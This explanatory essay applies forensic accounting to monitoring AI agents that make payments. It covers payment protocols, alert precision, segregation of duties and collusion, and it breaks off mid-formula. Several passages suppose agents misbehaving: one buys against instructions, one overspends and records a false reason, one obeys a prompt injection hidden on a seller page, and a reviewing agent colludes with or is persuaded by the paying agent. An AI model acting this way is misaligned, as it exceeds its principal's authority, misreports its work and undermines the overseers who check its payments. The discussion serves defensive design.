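# Monitoring AI agents with payment authority using forensic accounting methods

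## How agents pay, and how accountants watch people who pay

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out by operating other software. Some businesses now let agents spend money. An agent has payment authority when it can commit or transfer funds without a person approving each payment. Its principal is the person or organisation it pays on behalf of, and the counterparty is whoever receives the money. Companies have long given the same power to buyers, bookkeepers and treasurers, and some of them steal. Accountants have developed ways to limit what one payer can do alone, to test payments for signs of fraud, and to work out what happened when money goes missing. How far those methods apply to software is an open question.

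*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, distinguishes four levels of agent autonomy. At level 0 the software only recommends. At level 1 it executes pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At level 2 it acts freely within a policy and people review its work from time to time. At level 3 people set only broad goals and constraints. Payment authority starts at level 1. Some shopping products stay below level 1. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, for example, describes a consumer wallet in which a person reviews every spend request before the agent receives a card. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that the legal principal at every level remains a human or an institution, so a payment made by a company's agent is a payment by the company.

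### One supplier payment, with employees

Suppose a buyer in a firm's purchasing department sends a supplier a purchase order for 40 monitors at $150 each, or $6,000 in total. When the boxes arrive, a warehouse clerk counts 38 monitors and records that number on a goods receipt. The supplier sends the accounts department an invoice for 40.

Before anyone pays, a clerk or the accounting software compares the order, the goods receipt and the invoice line by line, which accountants call three-way matching. Here the price agrees but the quantity doesn't, so the invoice goes on hold until the supplier sends two more monitors or takes $300 off the bill. A manager then approves the corrected invoice, and a treasurer releases the bank transfer. At the end of the month, someone not involved in these steps reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank statement with the firm's ledger and investigating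 anything that appears in only one of them.

Matching is only as reliable as the documents are independent. A buyer who could also fill in the goods receipt could arrange for a supplier to bill for goods that were never delivered, split the money with the supplier, and produce three documents that agree. Firms therefore practise segregation of duties, dividing a transaction so that no single party can start, approve, carry out and record it. New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office gives examples in *Segregation of duties*. Employees who order assets may not confirm the delivery in the accounting system. Those who create vendor records may not process invoices, since anyone who does both can invent a vendor and pay it. The same employee may not make, approve and reconcile credit card payments. A well-known weakness of the rule is collusion between the parties it separates.

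### The same payment, with an agent

When an agent with a company card does the job instead, it searches for monitors, picks a supplier, fills the cart and enters the card number at the checkout. One program orders, approves and pays in perhaps a minute. The firm has committed the money before the supplier ships anything, so there is no unpaid invoice to put on hold. The agent may also keep the records, by filing the order confirmation and writing the ledger entry.

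The principal can rebuild some of the missing checks around the card. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes a service in which the company that holds the cards can approve or decline each purchase as it happens, based on the merchant, the amount and notes about the task. By default, the company has two seconds to answer before the card's standing rules apply, so in practice only another program is fast enough to approve purchases. After the charge settles, usually a day or two later, software can compare the settled amount with the authorised one. In Stripe's example, an agent authorises $75, the merchant takes $92, and the company disputes the $17 difference.

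That is a two-way match, which is weaker than a three-way match. Stripe gives the example of a supplier who ships part of an order but charges in full as one reason to compare amounts. But if the agent authorised the full price, the full price settles and the two amounts agree. The buyer discovers the missing goods only when someone counts the delivery. Data and computing time involve no physical delivery to count, and the agent that ordered them may be the only party on the buyer's side that handles what the supplier provided.

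Stripe also suggests that agents can scan past transactions, reconcile charges and file disputes. If a firm gives this work to the agent that did the buying, one party both makes and reconciles card payments, a combination on the Serious Fraud Office's list. Giving the work to a separate agent nominally divides the duties again, but both agents may run on the same model. Whether the division still protects the firm in that case is a question for the formal theory of divided duties.

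Three-way matching depends on a purchase order number that appears on all three documents, and agent purchases often lack one. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. Each record is accurate, but nothing ties the charge to the task. Luitel proposes a task reference, much like a purchase order number, that travels with every request and appears in each company's records, together with a signed statement of the task's limits. Stripe's cards can already carry an order number and an agent's identifier as notes, but this solves the problem only within one company's books, not across several.

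### How agents come to hold money

The simplest way for an agent to pay is by card. *Agent cards*, a help page from the business-banking company Mercury, describes a virtual card whose number and security code an agent can retrieve itself. Only a person can create such a card, change its limit or unfreeze it, so a misbehaving agent can lose no more than the limits on the cards it holds. In Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*, the principal also sets permissions and spending limits in advance. Stripe's sample code caps a card at $100 per purchase and $1,000 per month. An agent could get around the $100 cap by structuring, which means splitting a payment into smaller ones that each stay under a limit, but the monthly cap would still limit its total spending.

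Cards also give the payer the best chance of getting money back among the available payment routes. A cardholder can dispute a charge, and Stripe allows 110 days from the date the transaction clears. The dispute may not succeed, though, and Mercury holds a company responsible for its agent's purchases as it would for an employee's purchases on a corporate card.

An agent can also work through a bank connection. The principal logs in once and approves access, and the bank issues a token, a piece of data that the agent's software presents with each later instruction. Luitel describes the weakness of such standing access in online shopping, where a token the user approved weeks ago still works even if today's instruction forbids a purchase. Bank transfers are also harder to undo than card payments. The payer pushes the money out, and once the recipient's bank has credited it, recovery usually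 depends on the recipient's consent or a successful fraud claim.

A card number or a token carries little information about what the principal wanted. A mandate fills that gap: it is a signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The best-known scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and whose standardisation now continues in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. The current text, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers what it may pay. When no human will be present at the purchase, it works like this:

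1. The agent drafts "open" mandates that list constraints, such as a budget. The user reads and signs them on a trusted screen, which must run ordinary deterministic code with no language model involved. The mandates contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
2. The agent assembles a purchase, and the merchant returns a signed description of it. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase, which a cryptographic hash binds to the merchant's description.
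3. The company that holds the payment details checks the Payment Mandate against the user's constraints and releases a payment credential. The merchant makes its own check of the Checkout Mandate. Either can refuse.
4. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

To an accountant, an open mandate looks much like an approved purchase request, and a closed Checkout Mandate like a purchase order. AP2 has no equivalent of a goods receipt, since its receipts record whether the merchant and the processor accepted or rejected the mandates, not whether the goods arrived. The specification also allows one entity to play several or all of its five roles, so it permits segregation of duties but doesn't require it.

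AP2 doesn't move money itself. Whether a payment can be reversed depends on the payment rail, the system that settles it. The initial version of AP2 supports cards, and its overview lists real-time bank transfers as planned. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what each party saw, but as Luitel notes, they don't determine who bears the loss.

Agents can make very small purchases, such as a single database query, through x402, a protocol named after the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". When an agent requests something from a server, the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment authorisation and repeats the request. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and posts the payment to a blockchain, where it settles in about a second. The currency is nearly always USDC, a stablecoin, which is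 a digital token pegged to the dollar. Circle, which issues USDC, explains that x402 itself only negotiates the payment and leaves settlement to other systems. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed x402 and has since handed it to a foundation whose 40 members include Visa, Mastercard and Stripe (Linux Foundation, 2026).

The x402 Foundation's *Payment Schemes* lists three ways to charge. Under "exact", the buyer authorises the advertised price. Under "upto", the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use, so the buyer relies on the seller's meter. Under "batch-settlement", many small authorisations accumulate before they settle. Coinbase's *FAQ* states that "exact" and "upto" payments are irreversible once executed, and that a refund is a new transfer the seller chooses to make. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a similar scheme from Stripe and the payments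 blockchain Tempo, also has no built-in refund procedure. MPP's *Refunds* explains that the seller sends the money back in the basic charge flow.

The sums are small so far. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 settlements since May 2025, an average of roughly 26 cents. Ordinary scripts can also use x402 and leave the same record. After removing self-payments and other suspect flows, Hodge estimated that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million. These payments are still hard for existing systems to monitor because they fall below nearly every threshold for value and above nearly every threshold for number, and they can't be held for review between the agent's signature and the settlement. A later check can still find a bad payment but can't recover the money.

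### Control, audit and investigation

Three kinds of accounting work are relevant here, and people often confuse them. Internal controls are safeguards a firm builds into the work itself, such as spending limits, three-way matching and segregation of duties. In auditing, someone usually independent of the work checks whether the controls operate and the accounts are right. Forensic accountants investigate suspected fraud by tracing the money, establishing who did what, and assembling evidence that may have to stand up in court.

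Day-to-day monitoring of an agent is therefore mostly control and auditing. Forensic accountants add experience of how people disguise payments and a strict view of which records an investigator will need later. They would recognise the items on Gong's list for agents: who authorised the action, what mandate constrained it, which counterparty the agent chose, whether the service was delivered, and how to reconstruct all of this afterwards.

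Auditors traditionally examine a sample of transactions some time after they occur. Continuous auditing instead runs automated tests on every transaction, as it occurs or soon after. A test might check for two invoices with the same number, or for a vendor that shares a bank account with an employee. A transaction that fails a test is flagged as an exception for someone to review.

Anomaly detection uses statistics to identify what most records look like and flag those that differ, such as records from a supplier whose invoices suddenly double. It can detect fraud without a separate rule for each kind. However, it may flag a legitimate payment because it is unusual, such as a firm's first purchase from an honest supplier, and miss a fake invoice that copies last month's real one.

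### Four causes of loss

Suppose the ledger shows $9,000 for monitors that should have cost $6,000. At least four different stories could lie behind that line.

The agent may have made an error, perhaps by choosing the wrong model. An outsider may have manipulated it, usually through prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page or document that the agent treats as an instruction. Here, the seller's page might have contained a hidden notice of a budget increase. The agent may also have committed misconduct. In that case, it had the right price and limit but overspent to finish its task, then entered a false reason in the records. Or the agent may have done everything properly and a genuine supplier overcharged.

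The ledger entry is the same in all four cases, so investigators need other evidence to tell them apart. They can detect an overcharge by comparing the order with the invoice. They can detect manipulation, if at all, from a log of what the agent read before it paid. Error and misconduct are the hardest to tell apart because, in people, they differ by intent, which investigators usually infer from concealment. A false entry in the records would similarly suggest misconduct by an agent, although language models also produce false statements by mistake.

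The cause of a bad payment also affects how a company can recover the money. Under Mercury's terms, a company is responsible for what its own agent buys, but if an outsider steals the card details, the ordinary fraud process applies. A payment triggered by a planted instruction does not fit neatly into either category, because an outsider caused it but nobody stole the card. Controls also target different causes. The Serious Fraud Office describes segregation of duties as a control against internal fraud, so its natural target is the agent's own misconduct. A separate count of the goods would also catch a supplier who delivers too few, but it would not help with an agent that orders the wrong monitors by mistake.

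### The fraud triangle

Accountants' standard explanation of occupational fraud, which is fraud against an employer by someone who works for it, is the fraud triangle of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. It goes back to the criminologist Donald Cressey, who interviewed imprisoned embezzlers around 1950. The pressure is often a debt the person feels unable to admit to. The opportunity is access to money and a fair chance of escaping notice. The rationalisation, such as "I'm only borrowing it", lets them go on thinking of themselves as honest. Auditors use the triangle to decide where to look for fraud.

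Opportunity applies to software as it does to people. An agent that can create a vendor, approve an invoice and release the payment has the same opportunity for fraud as a bookkeeper who can do all three, and the remedy in both cases is to take away one of those permissions.

It is less clear how pressure applies to an agent. An agent has no mortgage or gambling debts, so the signs that investigators look for in a person's private life are useless. But it does have a task, and perhaps a target that it can't meet within the rules. Experiments can test whether a hard target pushes an agent towards improper payments the way debt pushes a person, without first deciding whether the agent feels anything.

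Rationalisation is the part of Cressey's account that applies least well to AI agents. In people, he argued, it protects their self-image. Many language models write out reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search that text for passages that read like excuses. But it's uncertain whether an excuse helps cause the payment or merely accompanies it, and an agent might well make the same payment without writing one.

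For agents, the fraud triangle mostly reduces to opportunity, and it concerns only one of the four causes of loss. It still applies in full to the people around the agent. An employee with debts who writes the agent's instructions or maintains its list of approved vendors can use the agent to commit ordinary occupational fraud.

### Measuring a monitor

A monitor, whether a person or a program, flags each payment or lets it pass. Suppose one examines 10,000 payments, of which 100 are improper. The counts below are invented.

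| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper payments | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Proper payments | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all payments that are improper, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of improper payments that the monitor flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of proper payments that it flags, 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are improper, 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

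The detection rate and precision are easy to confuse because both count the same 80 payments. They divide by different totals, so a monitor can do well on one and badly on the other. Precision is easier to measure, because a firm only has to investigate all 575 flagged payments. To measure the detection rate, it would also have to find the 20 improper payments that the monitor passed, which it could do only by some other means, such as a tip from an employee or a test with planted fakes.

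## False alarms: the arithmetic and the burden on reviewers

The example monitor's precision is 14% if one payment in a hundred is improper. Improper payments are probably much rarer in most companies, and precision falls as they become rarer.

### Precision when improper payments are rare

Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. Improper payments that the monitor flags make up a share bd of all payments, and proper payments that it flags make up a share (1 − b)f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

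precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, applied to alerts.

Suppose a company's agents make a million payments, of which one in 10,000 is improper. The monitor detects 80% of the improper payments and flags 1% of the proper ones. It flags 80 of the 100 improper payments and 9,999 of the 999,900 proper ones. Its precision is 80 out of 10,079, or about 0.8%, so reviewers have to check about 126 alerts, on average, for each improper payment among them.

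Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more than improving detection, since even if the monitor caught all 100 improper payments, only 1% of its alerts would be right. For half the alerts to be right at 80% detection, the monitor could flag no more than 80 proper payments, or about one in 12,500. People who hear "80% detection, 1% false positives" tend to expect that most alerts are right, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) applies the same reasoning to computer security, where an analyst gets through roughly 12 alerts an hour. At that speed, one person would need about five months to review the 10,079 payment alerts.

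### Many tests at once

Few monitors consist of a single test. A bank described in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) runs every transaction through 70 to 100 rules. If each of k tests flags a share a of proper payments, and the tests err independently, a proper payment passes all of them with probability (1 − a)^k. The chance that at least one test flags it is

1 − (1 − a)^k

If each test wrongly flags 1% of proper payments, and the tests err independently, ten tests together flag 9.6% of proper payments, 70 tests flag 51%, and 100 tests flag 63%. To keep the total at 1% with 100 tests, each test could flag only about one proper payment in 10,000.

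Independence here means that a proper payment that fails one test is no more likely than any other to fail the next. Real tests usually overlap. A large first payment to a foreign supplier may fail a test for new vendors, another for large amounts and a third for foreign accounts. The false alarms then fall on fewer payments, and the formula overstates how many payments need a review. With 70 tests, the share of proper payments flagged could range from 1%, if every test flagged the same ones, to 70%, if no two tests flagged the same one. A firm can find its own share by running its tests on a few months of old payments.

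More tests also catch more fraud, provided they look for different kinds. The value of a new test therefore depends on how many improper payments it alone would catch, compared with how many proper payments it alone would flag.

Firms can also lower the false-positive rate of their existing tests. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, describes how banks sort customers into groups with similar behaviour and set separate thresholds for each. Where banks grouped customers badly, they got more false alarms and left some higher risks unmonitored. The same would presumably hold for agents, since one that buys computing time every few seconds needs different limits from one that books flights.

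### A second stage of screening

Tests can also run in sequence, so that the second test examines only payments the first flagged and reviewers see only those both flagged. Before any test, the odds that a payment is improper are 1 to 9,999. By Bayes' rule, a flag from the first test multiplies these odds by d/f, which is 80, and a flag from an independent second test multiplies them again by that test's own ratio.

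*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes a second stage of this kind, a model that scores alerts after a bank's rules have raised them. On real banking data, the model removed 80% of the false alerts and kept over 90% of the true ones. The table applies those rates to the million payments, then shows a hypothetical second test as good as the first.

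| Screening | Improper payments flagged | Proper payments flagged | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 80% |
| Followed by a test that keeps 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones | 72 | 2,000 | 3.5% | 72% |
| Followed by a test that keeps 80% of true alerts and 1% of false ones | 64 | 100 | 39% | 64% |

Detection always falls, because an improper payment now has to fail both tests to be flagged. The harm from missed payments can outweigh the benefit of fewer reviews. According to the review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51% but detected only 80% of suspicious cases.

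Independence between the two tests is also harder to achieve than it seems. A second test that uses the same data as the first tends to repeat its mistakes, such as flagging an honest supplier because it is new. Counting the delivered goods or comparing the payment with the signed mandate adds evidence that the first test didn't have.

Someone also has to check the alerts that the second test discards. One bank in the HKMA review closes low-scoring alerts automatically and inspects a sample of them. When fraud is rare, a sample with no fraud in it is weak evidence that the rest are harmless. In the table's middle row, the second test discards 8,007 alerts, of which 8 are improper payments. A random sample of 500 would have about a 60% chance of containing none of the 8.

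### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the payment is improper, L is the loss that the review could still recover or prevent, and c is the cost of the review. For an average alert, p is the monitor's precision.

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, provides a usable figure for c. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) assumes that a bank takes 20 minutes, at $49 an hour, to decide whether a suspicious case merits a report, which comes to $16.33 per case. At that price and a precision of 0.8%, a review pays only if the recoverable loss is above about $2,060. The threshold is $470 at 3.5% precision and $42 at 39%. If a supplier bills for 40 monitors and delivers 38, the $300 at stake would justify a review only at 39% precision. Reviewing 12 alerts an hour would lower the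 $2,060 threshold to about $510.

For tiny payments, the condition rules out human review of individual payments. The x402 payments that Hodge counted averaged roughly 26 cents, so a $16 review would lose money even if the payment were certainly improper. At 0.8% precision, the review could cost at most a fifth of a cent. Only software might cost that little, and researchers have measured its cost in simulated agent payments. People can still review a seller or an agent instead of a single payment. A seller that overcharges by 10 cents on each of 200,000 payments has taken $20,000, which easily covers the cost of an investigation, but the loss has to build up before anyone would notice it.

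L counts only what is recoverable, so once a payment that the payer can't recall has settled, L is zero for that payment unless the seller chooses to refund it. A review is then worthwhile only if it prevents further losses. A review before settlement keeps L at the full amount but adds the cost of delay to c, and at 0.8% precision about 125 proper payments are delayed for every improper one stopped. For card payments, L falls between zero and the full amount because a dispute may succeed. If a dispute over $3,000 has an even chance of success, the recoverable loss is $1,500, which isn't enough to justify a $16 review at that precision.

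### The burden in banks

Internal auditors face the same problem when they are flooded with exceptions, but banks have the most experience with it in payments. The law requires banks to watch for money laundering and report suspicious customers. In the United States, they report by filing a suspicious activity report with FinCEN.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the 2018 costs of 11 banks, which it notes don't represent the whole industry. At one community bank, about 7,000 alerts led to 60 investigations and nine reports, or one report for every 780 alerts. The bank's staff and contractors cost an estimated $4,088 per report, or about $5 per alert. On average, 83% of the banks' reporting costs went on monitoring and investigating alerts, and only 7% on writing and filing the reports. The cost per report ranged from about $300 to $18,000. The bank with the lowest cost per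 report mostly reported structuring of cash deposits, which took under two hours a report. The bank with the highest filed two reports about possible fraud involving older customers, which took around 80 hours each.

*Getting to Effectiveness*, published by the Bank Policy Institute, the industry's lobby group, gives a much larger count. In it, 19 large US banks reported that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 reports. That is roughly one report for every 25 alerts, but the ratio is inexact because, as FinCEN notes, the alerts concerned only money laundering while the reports also covered fraud, and a single report can combine several cases.

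The industry and the regulator also disagree about how long a report takes. SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, a summary of a letter from bank trade groups, gives 21.41 hours, while FinCEN estimates 1.98. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in which work is counted. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) divided all the hours worked by the staff involved by the number of reports filed, so its figure includes time spent on alerts that didn't lead to a report. FinCEN's 2020 estimate left out time spent reviewing alerts because the agency lacked the data.

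Regulation also adds to the burden on reviewers. In *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, Court (2026) told Congress on behalf of the large banks that banks over-report because regulators punish omissions. In 2020 FinCEN assumed that a bank took 25 minutes to document each decision not to report, longer than it took to make the decision. In October 2025 FinCEN told banks that they needn't document those decisions, and Court wants that guidance turned into a rule. Banks can't simply reduce the number of alerts either, because FinCEN has fined some for capping alerts at the number their staff could handle. A company that monitors its own agents for its own protection is usually freer to set its thresholds by what a review is worth.

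### Where the 90 to 95% figure comes from

A common claim is that 90 to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* puts the share at "over 90%", and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) says it can be over 98%, but both papers take their figures from earlier publications. *State Of False Positives In AML Screening* (Rees, 2026), a software vendor's web page, gives a range of 85 to 95%.

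Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, collected the industry's estimates from four consulting firms (PwC, EY, Bain and McKinsey). The oldest is in a September 2010 PwC paper on tuning monitoring systems, and the 90 to 95% range probably started there. These estimates are weak evidence because the firms sell advice on the problem, and a bank whose monitoring works well has less reason to hire them. A survey published three months before PwC's paper by ACAMS (2010), a professional body for anti-money-laundering staff, similarly found that less than 10% of alerts typically led to an investigation, though an alert that nobody investigates further isn't necessarily false.

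Redhead also conducted 63 interviews with people in banking, regulation, law enforcement and related fields. Interviewees most often estimated that 80 to 90% of alerts are false and that 2 to 10% become reports. They estimated that 50 to 60% of suspicions raised by a bank's front-office staff, who already know the customer, become reports.

Regulators give few figures on false alarms. HKMA confirms "high volumes of false positive alerts" but gives no rate. The best official count is GAO's, from one community bank, where 99.9% of alerts didn't lead to a report. It seems safe to say that the great majority of alerts don't lead to one. The range of 90 to 95% is a consultants' estimate and may be too low, judging by the two actual counts.

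The meaning of "false" is also uncertain. In practice, an alert counts as false if an investigator dismissed it. One of Redhead's interviewees explained that customers ring the bank when someone steals from them, but "launderers don't leave a calling card". The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* says there is "no gold standard" for labelling past cases as suspicious or not. Agent payments should be easier to label, since the principal can often compare a purchase with what it asked for.

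### How reviewers change when most alerts are false

The break-even figures above assume a reviewer recognises every improper payment in the queue. Alert fatigue, the loss of attention as false alarms pile up, makes that unlikely.

Psychologists have studied a closely related effect in people who search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. Targets in cancer screening and baggage checks are about as rare as improper payments in a bad queue. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts their prevalence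 at well below 1%.

If payment reviewers behaved like Wolfe's subjects, a second stage of screening would look better than it does in the table. With the first test alone, 0.8% of the payments in the queue would be improper, and reviewers would miss about 30% of the 80 and find 56. With the stricter second test added, 39% would be improper, and reviewers would miss perhaps 7% of the 64 and find about 60. They would find slightly more improper payments even though the second test had discarded 16. This is only a rough estimate, because looking for a weapon in an X-ray image is very different from comparing an invoice with an order.

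Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested a task closer to payment review. They asked volunteers, recruited mainly through university computing courses and mailing lists, to act as junior security analysts. Each volunteer used a written guide to judge a list of alarms about logins from two cities too far apart for one traveller. Half the alarms were false for 25 volunteers, and 86% were false for 26. The second group took 40% longer and had a median precision of 33%, against 80% in the first group. The groups didn't differ significantly in the share of true alarms they caught.

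Bayes' rule accounts for most of the difference in precision between the two groups, although Layman and Roden conclude that fewer false alarms would make analysts much more accurate. An analyst who escalates 78% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% with the first group's alarms and 39% with the second's, without judging any alarm differently. In the experiment, both groups judged about three quarters of the alarms correctly. The extra time matters, but the experiment doesn't show that people got worse at telling true alarms from false ones. That may happen only when targets are rarer. In an earlier study of phishing emails by Sawyer and Hancock, which Layman and Roden cite, detection fell only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

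In experiments on unreliable alarms, people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on it about that often. When people could not check the alarms, they tended to accept all of them or ignore all of them. An alert about an agent's payment should therefore reach the reviewer with the mandate, the order and the log of what the agent read.

Remedies for the low-prevalence effect have mostly disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cancers to the queue did no better than having two people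 read every image. Planting fake improper payments would still let a firm measure how many improper payments its reviewers miss.

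## Dividing duties among agents: what theory guarantees

Reviewers can stop only the bad payments they recognise. Segregation of duties can stop a bad payment earlier, because a dishonest party that can't complete a purchase alone must first persuade a second party to help. Computer scientists have worked out exactly what this division guarantees, and economists have studied when the second party agrees to help. Most of this theory assumes that the parties are people.

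### Incompatible duties

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, state the rule with a number k: no k − 1 users may together hold all the permissions a task needs. With k = 2, nobody can complete the task alone. Their example is a purchase in four steps:

1. Order the goods and record the order.
2. Record the invoice and check it against the order.
3. Check that the goods have arrived and match the invoice.
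4. Authorise payment.

A firm might require at least three users for each purchase and also forbid anyone to both order (step 1) and authorise payment (step 4), making those steps an incompatible pair. The first rule alone would let one user order and pay while another handles invoices and a third checks deliveries. An agent with a company card does both incompatible steps at the checkout.

Under static segregation, an administrator assigns permissions so that no user holds two incompatible permissions at once. Under dynamic segregation, a user may hold both, but the system keeps a history of each purchase and stops anyone who has performed one step from performing the other. Static segregation is simpler because it needs no history, but Li and colleagues point out a loophole. Suppose Bob orders some goods, and an administrator then replaces his permission to order with permission to authorise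 payments. Bob can now authorise payment for his own order, even though he never held both permissions at the same time.

The loophole is wider for agents, because an operator can give a running agent a new role in seconds, with its memory of the earlier order intact. A history closes it only if the system recognises the agent in its new role. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, an agent can grant permissions to agents it has created but never to itself. If that were a system's only rule, a parent agent could still direct two children, one that orders and one that pays. This would formally satisfy k = 2 even though one agent made both decisions. A firm should therefore count two agents as one if the same party can direct both.

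It can also be hard to tell whether a large organisation has divided its duties properly. Companies usually bundle permissions into roles, such as buyer or treasurer, and list the roles that no user may combine. A computer can quickly check that everyone obeys the list, but the list may not enforce the policy. If an administrator puts all four purchasing permissions into one role, a ban on combining roles won't stop a single user from using all of them. Li and colleagues proved that checking whether the list enforces the policy is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, although standard logic solvers are often fast enough in practice. A firm with six agents can easily check, because there are only 64 possible groups of agents to test.

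### The Clark–Wilson model

The four-step purchase comes from a model that David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published in 1987. They argued that commercial systems mainly need protection against fraud and error, while military systems mainly need secrecy.

The Clark–Wilson model has two main parts, well-formed transactions and segregation of duties. Well-formed transactions keep the books consistent with one another by letting users change the accounts only through certified programs. A payment program, for example, must reduce the cash balance and the supplier's outstanding bill by the same amount. Segregation of duties keeps the books consistent with the outside world. The system stores a list of which user may run which program on which data, and whoever certifies a program may not run it.

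In the model, people must do the second part because, in a passage Li and colleagues quote, computers "do not normally have direct sensors to monitor the real world". If a buyer and a clerk both record 40 monitors, the true number is probably 40, because the clerk counted the boxes independently. Two agents that both read the supplier's order confirmation would satisfy the formal rule, but the second would add no new information.

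Well-formed transactions suit agents better because software can enforce them on software. *L3M* describes a pattern in which no party both writes and runs a program, and an approval between the two steps specifies the program's exact bytes. The same precision helps with payments. If a manager approves "the March invoice", someone can change the bank account number afterwards. But an approval that contains a cryptographic hash of the whole instruction becomes invalid if anyone alters a digit. AP2's closed mandates use a hash in this way.

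A payment system can divide duties sensibly without strictly following the rules of Clark and Wilson's model. Nash and Poland examined one such system, a commercial product widely used for financial transactions.

### Bribing the supervisor

Dividing duties protects a firm only while the parties don't collude. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986), Tirole analysed when they will collude. His model has a principal, an agent who does the work and a supervisor who watches the agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something the agent wants to hide, and can suppress that proof but can't forge any. The proof in Tirole's model concerns the agent's productivity, but the same reasoning applies to payments.

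Let G be what the agent gains if the proof stays hidden, so G is the most the agent would pay for silence. Let s be the share of a bribe that the supervisor keeps after the cost of arranging and concealing it, and let R be the principal's reward for a report. In simplified form, the supervisor reports if

R > sG

Suppose a buyer and a supplier have overcharged a firm by $3,000, and a clerk has the proof. If concealing a bribe uses up half its value, the clerk can keep at most $1,500 for staying silent, so a reward above $1,500 makes reporting the better choice. If bribes cost nothing to conceal, the reward would have to match the full $3,000, and the firm would gain only from any fraud the report deterred. Tirole concludes that such coalitions can considerably reduce supervision and communication within an organisation.

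Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended the model to an agent who bribes the supervisor in advance not to look, so there is never any proof to suppress. They found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Automated payment monitoring is often cheap, which makes this condition easier to meet, but only if nobody can switch the monitoring off unnoticed.

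A software supervisor ordinarily has no use for money, but other things could take the place of sG. One is the supervisor's own objective. If a firm trains or instructs a reviewing agent to keep orders moving, every flag counts against the agent, so R is negative even if no one offers it anything. Another is persuasion, because the paying agent can easily write a convincing explanation for a bad payment. A third is a shared disposition, because two copies of one model may reach the same wrong conclusion without communicating. Researchers have also observed collusion between agents in experiments.

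The economist's remedy of a larger reward has no effect on a model whose training is over. A firm can instead retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or restrict what the two agents tell each other. For example, it can give the reviewing agent the order, the mandate and the delivery count as separate fields, without the paying agent's explanation. This conflicts with the advice to show reviewers the log of what the paying agent read before it paid. A human reviewer may spot a planted instruction in that log, but a reviewing agent may obey it.

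Ordinary bribery also remains possible. If one employee configures both agents, an outsider has to bribe only that employee, who can set the payer to make fraudulent payments and the reviewer to let them through.

### When both checkers miss

Segregation of duties also protects against honest mistakes. Li and colleagues quote a 1973 observation by the computer scientist Roger Needham that, with two keys, no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" can defeat a safeguard. This holds if whatever defeats one key does not also defeat the other.

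Suppose a payment goes ahead only if two checkers pass it. The first misses a share p of improper payments and the second misses a share q. If they err independently, the share missed by both is pq. With p = q = 0.1, that is 0.01, so 10 of 1,000 improper payments get through. If the second checker misses exactly the payments the first one misses, 100 get through, as many as with one checker.

Between these extremes, the joint miss rate depends on the correlation ρ between the two checkers' misses:

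share both miss = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

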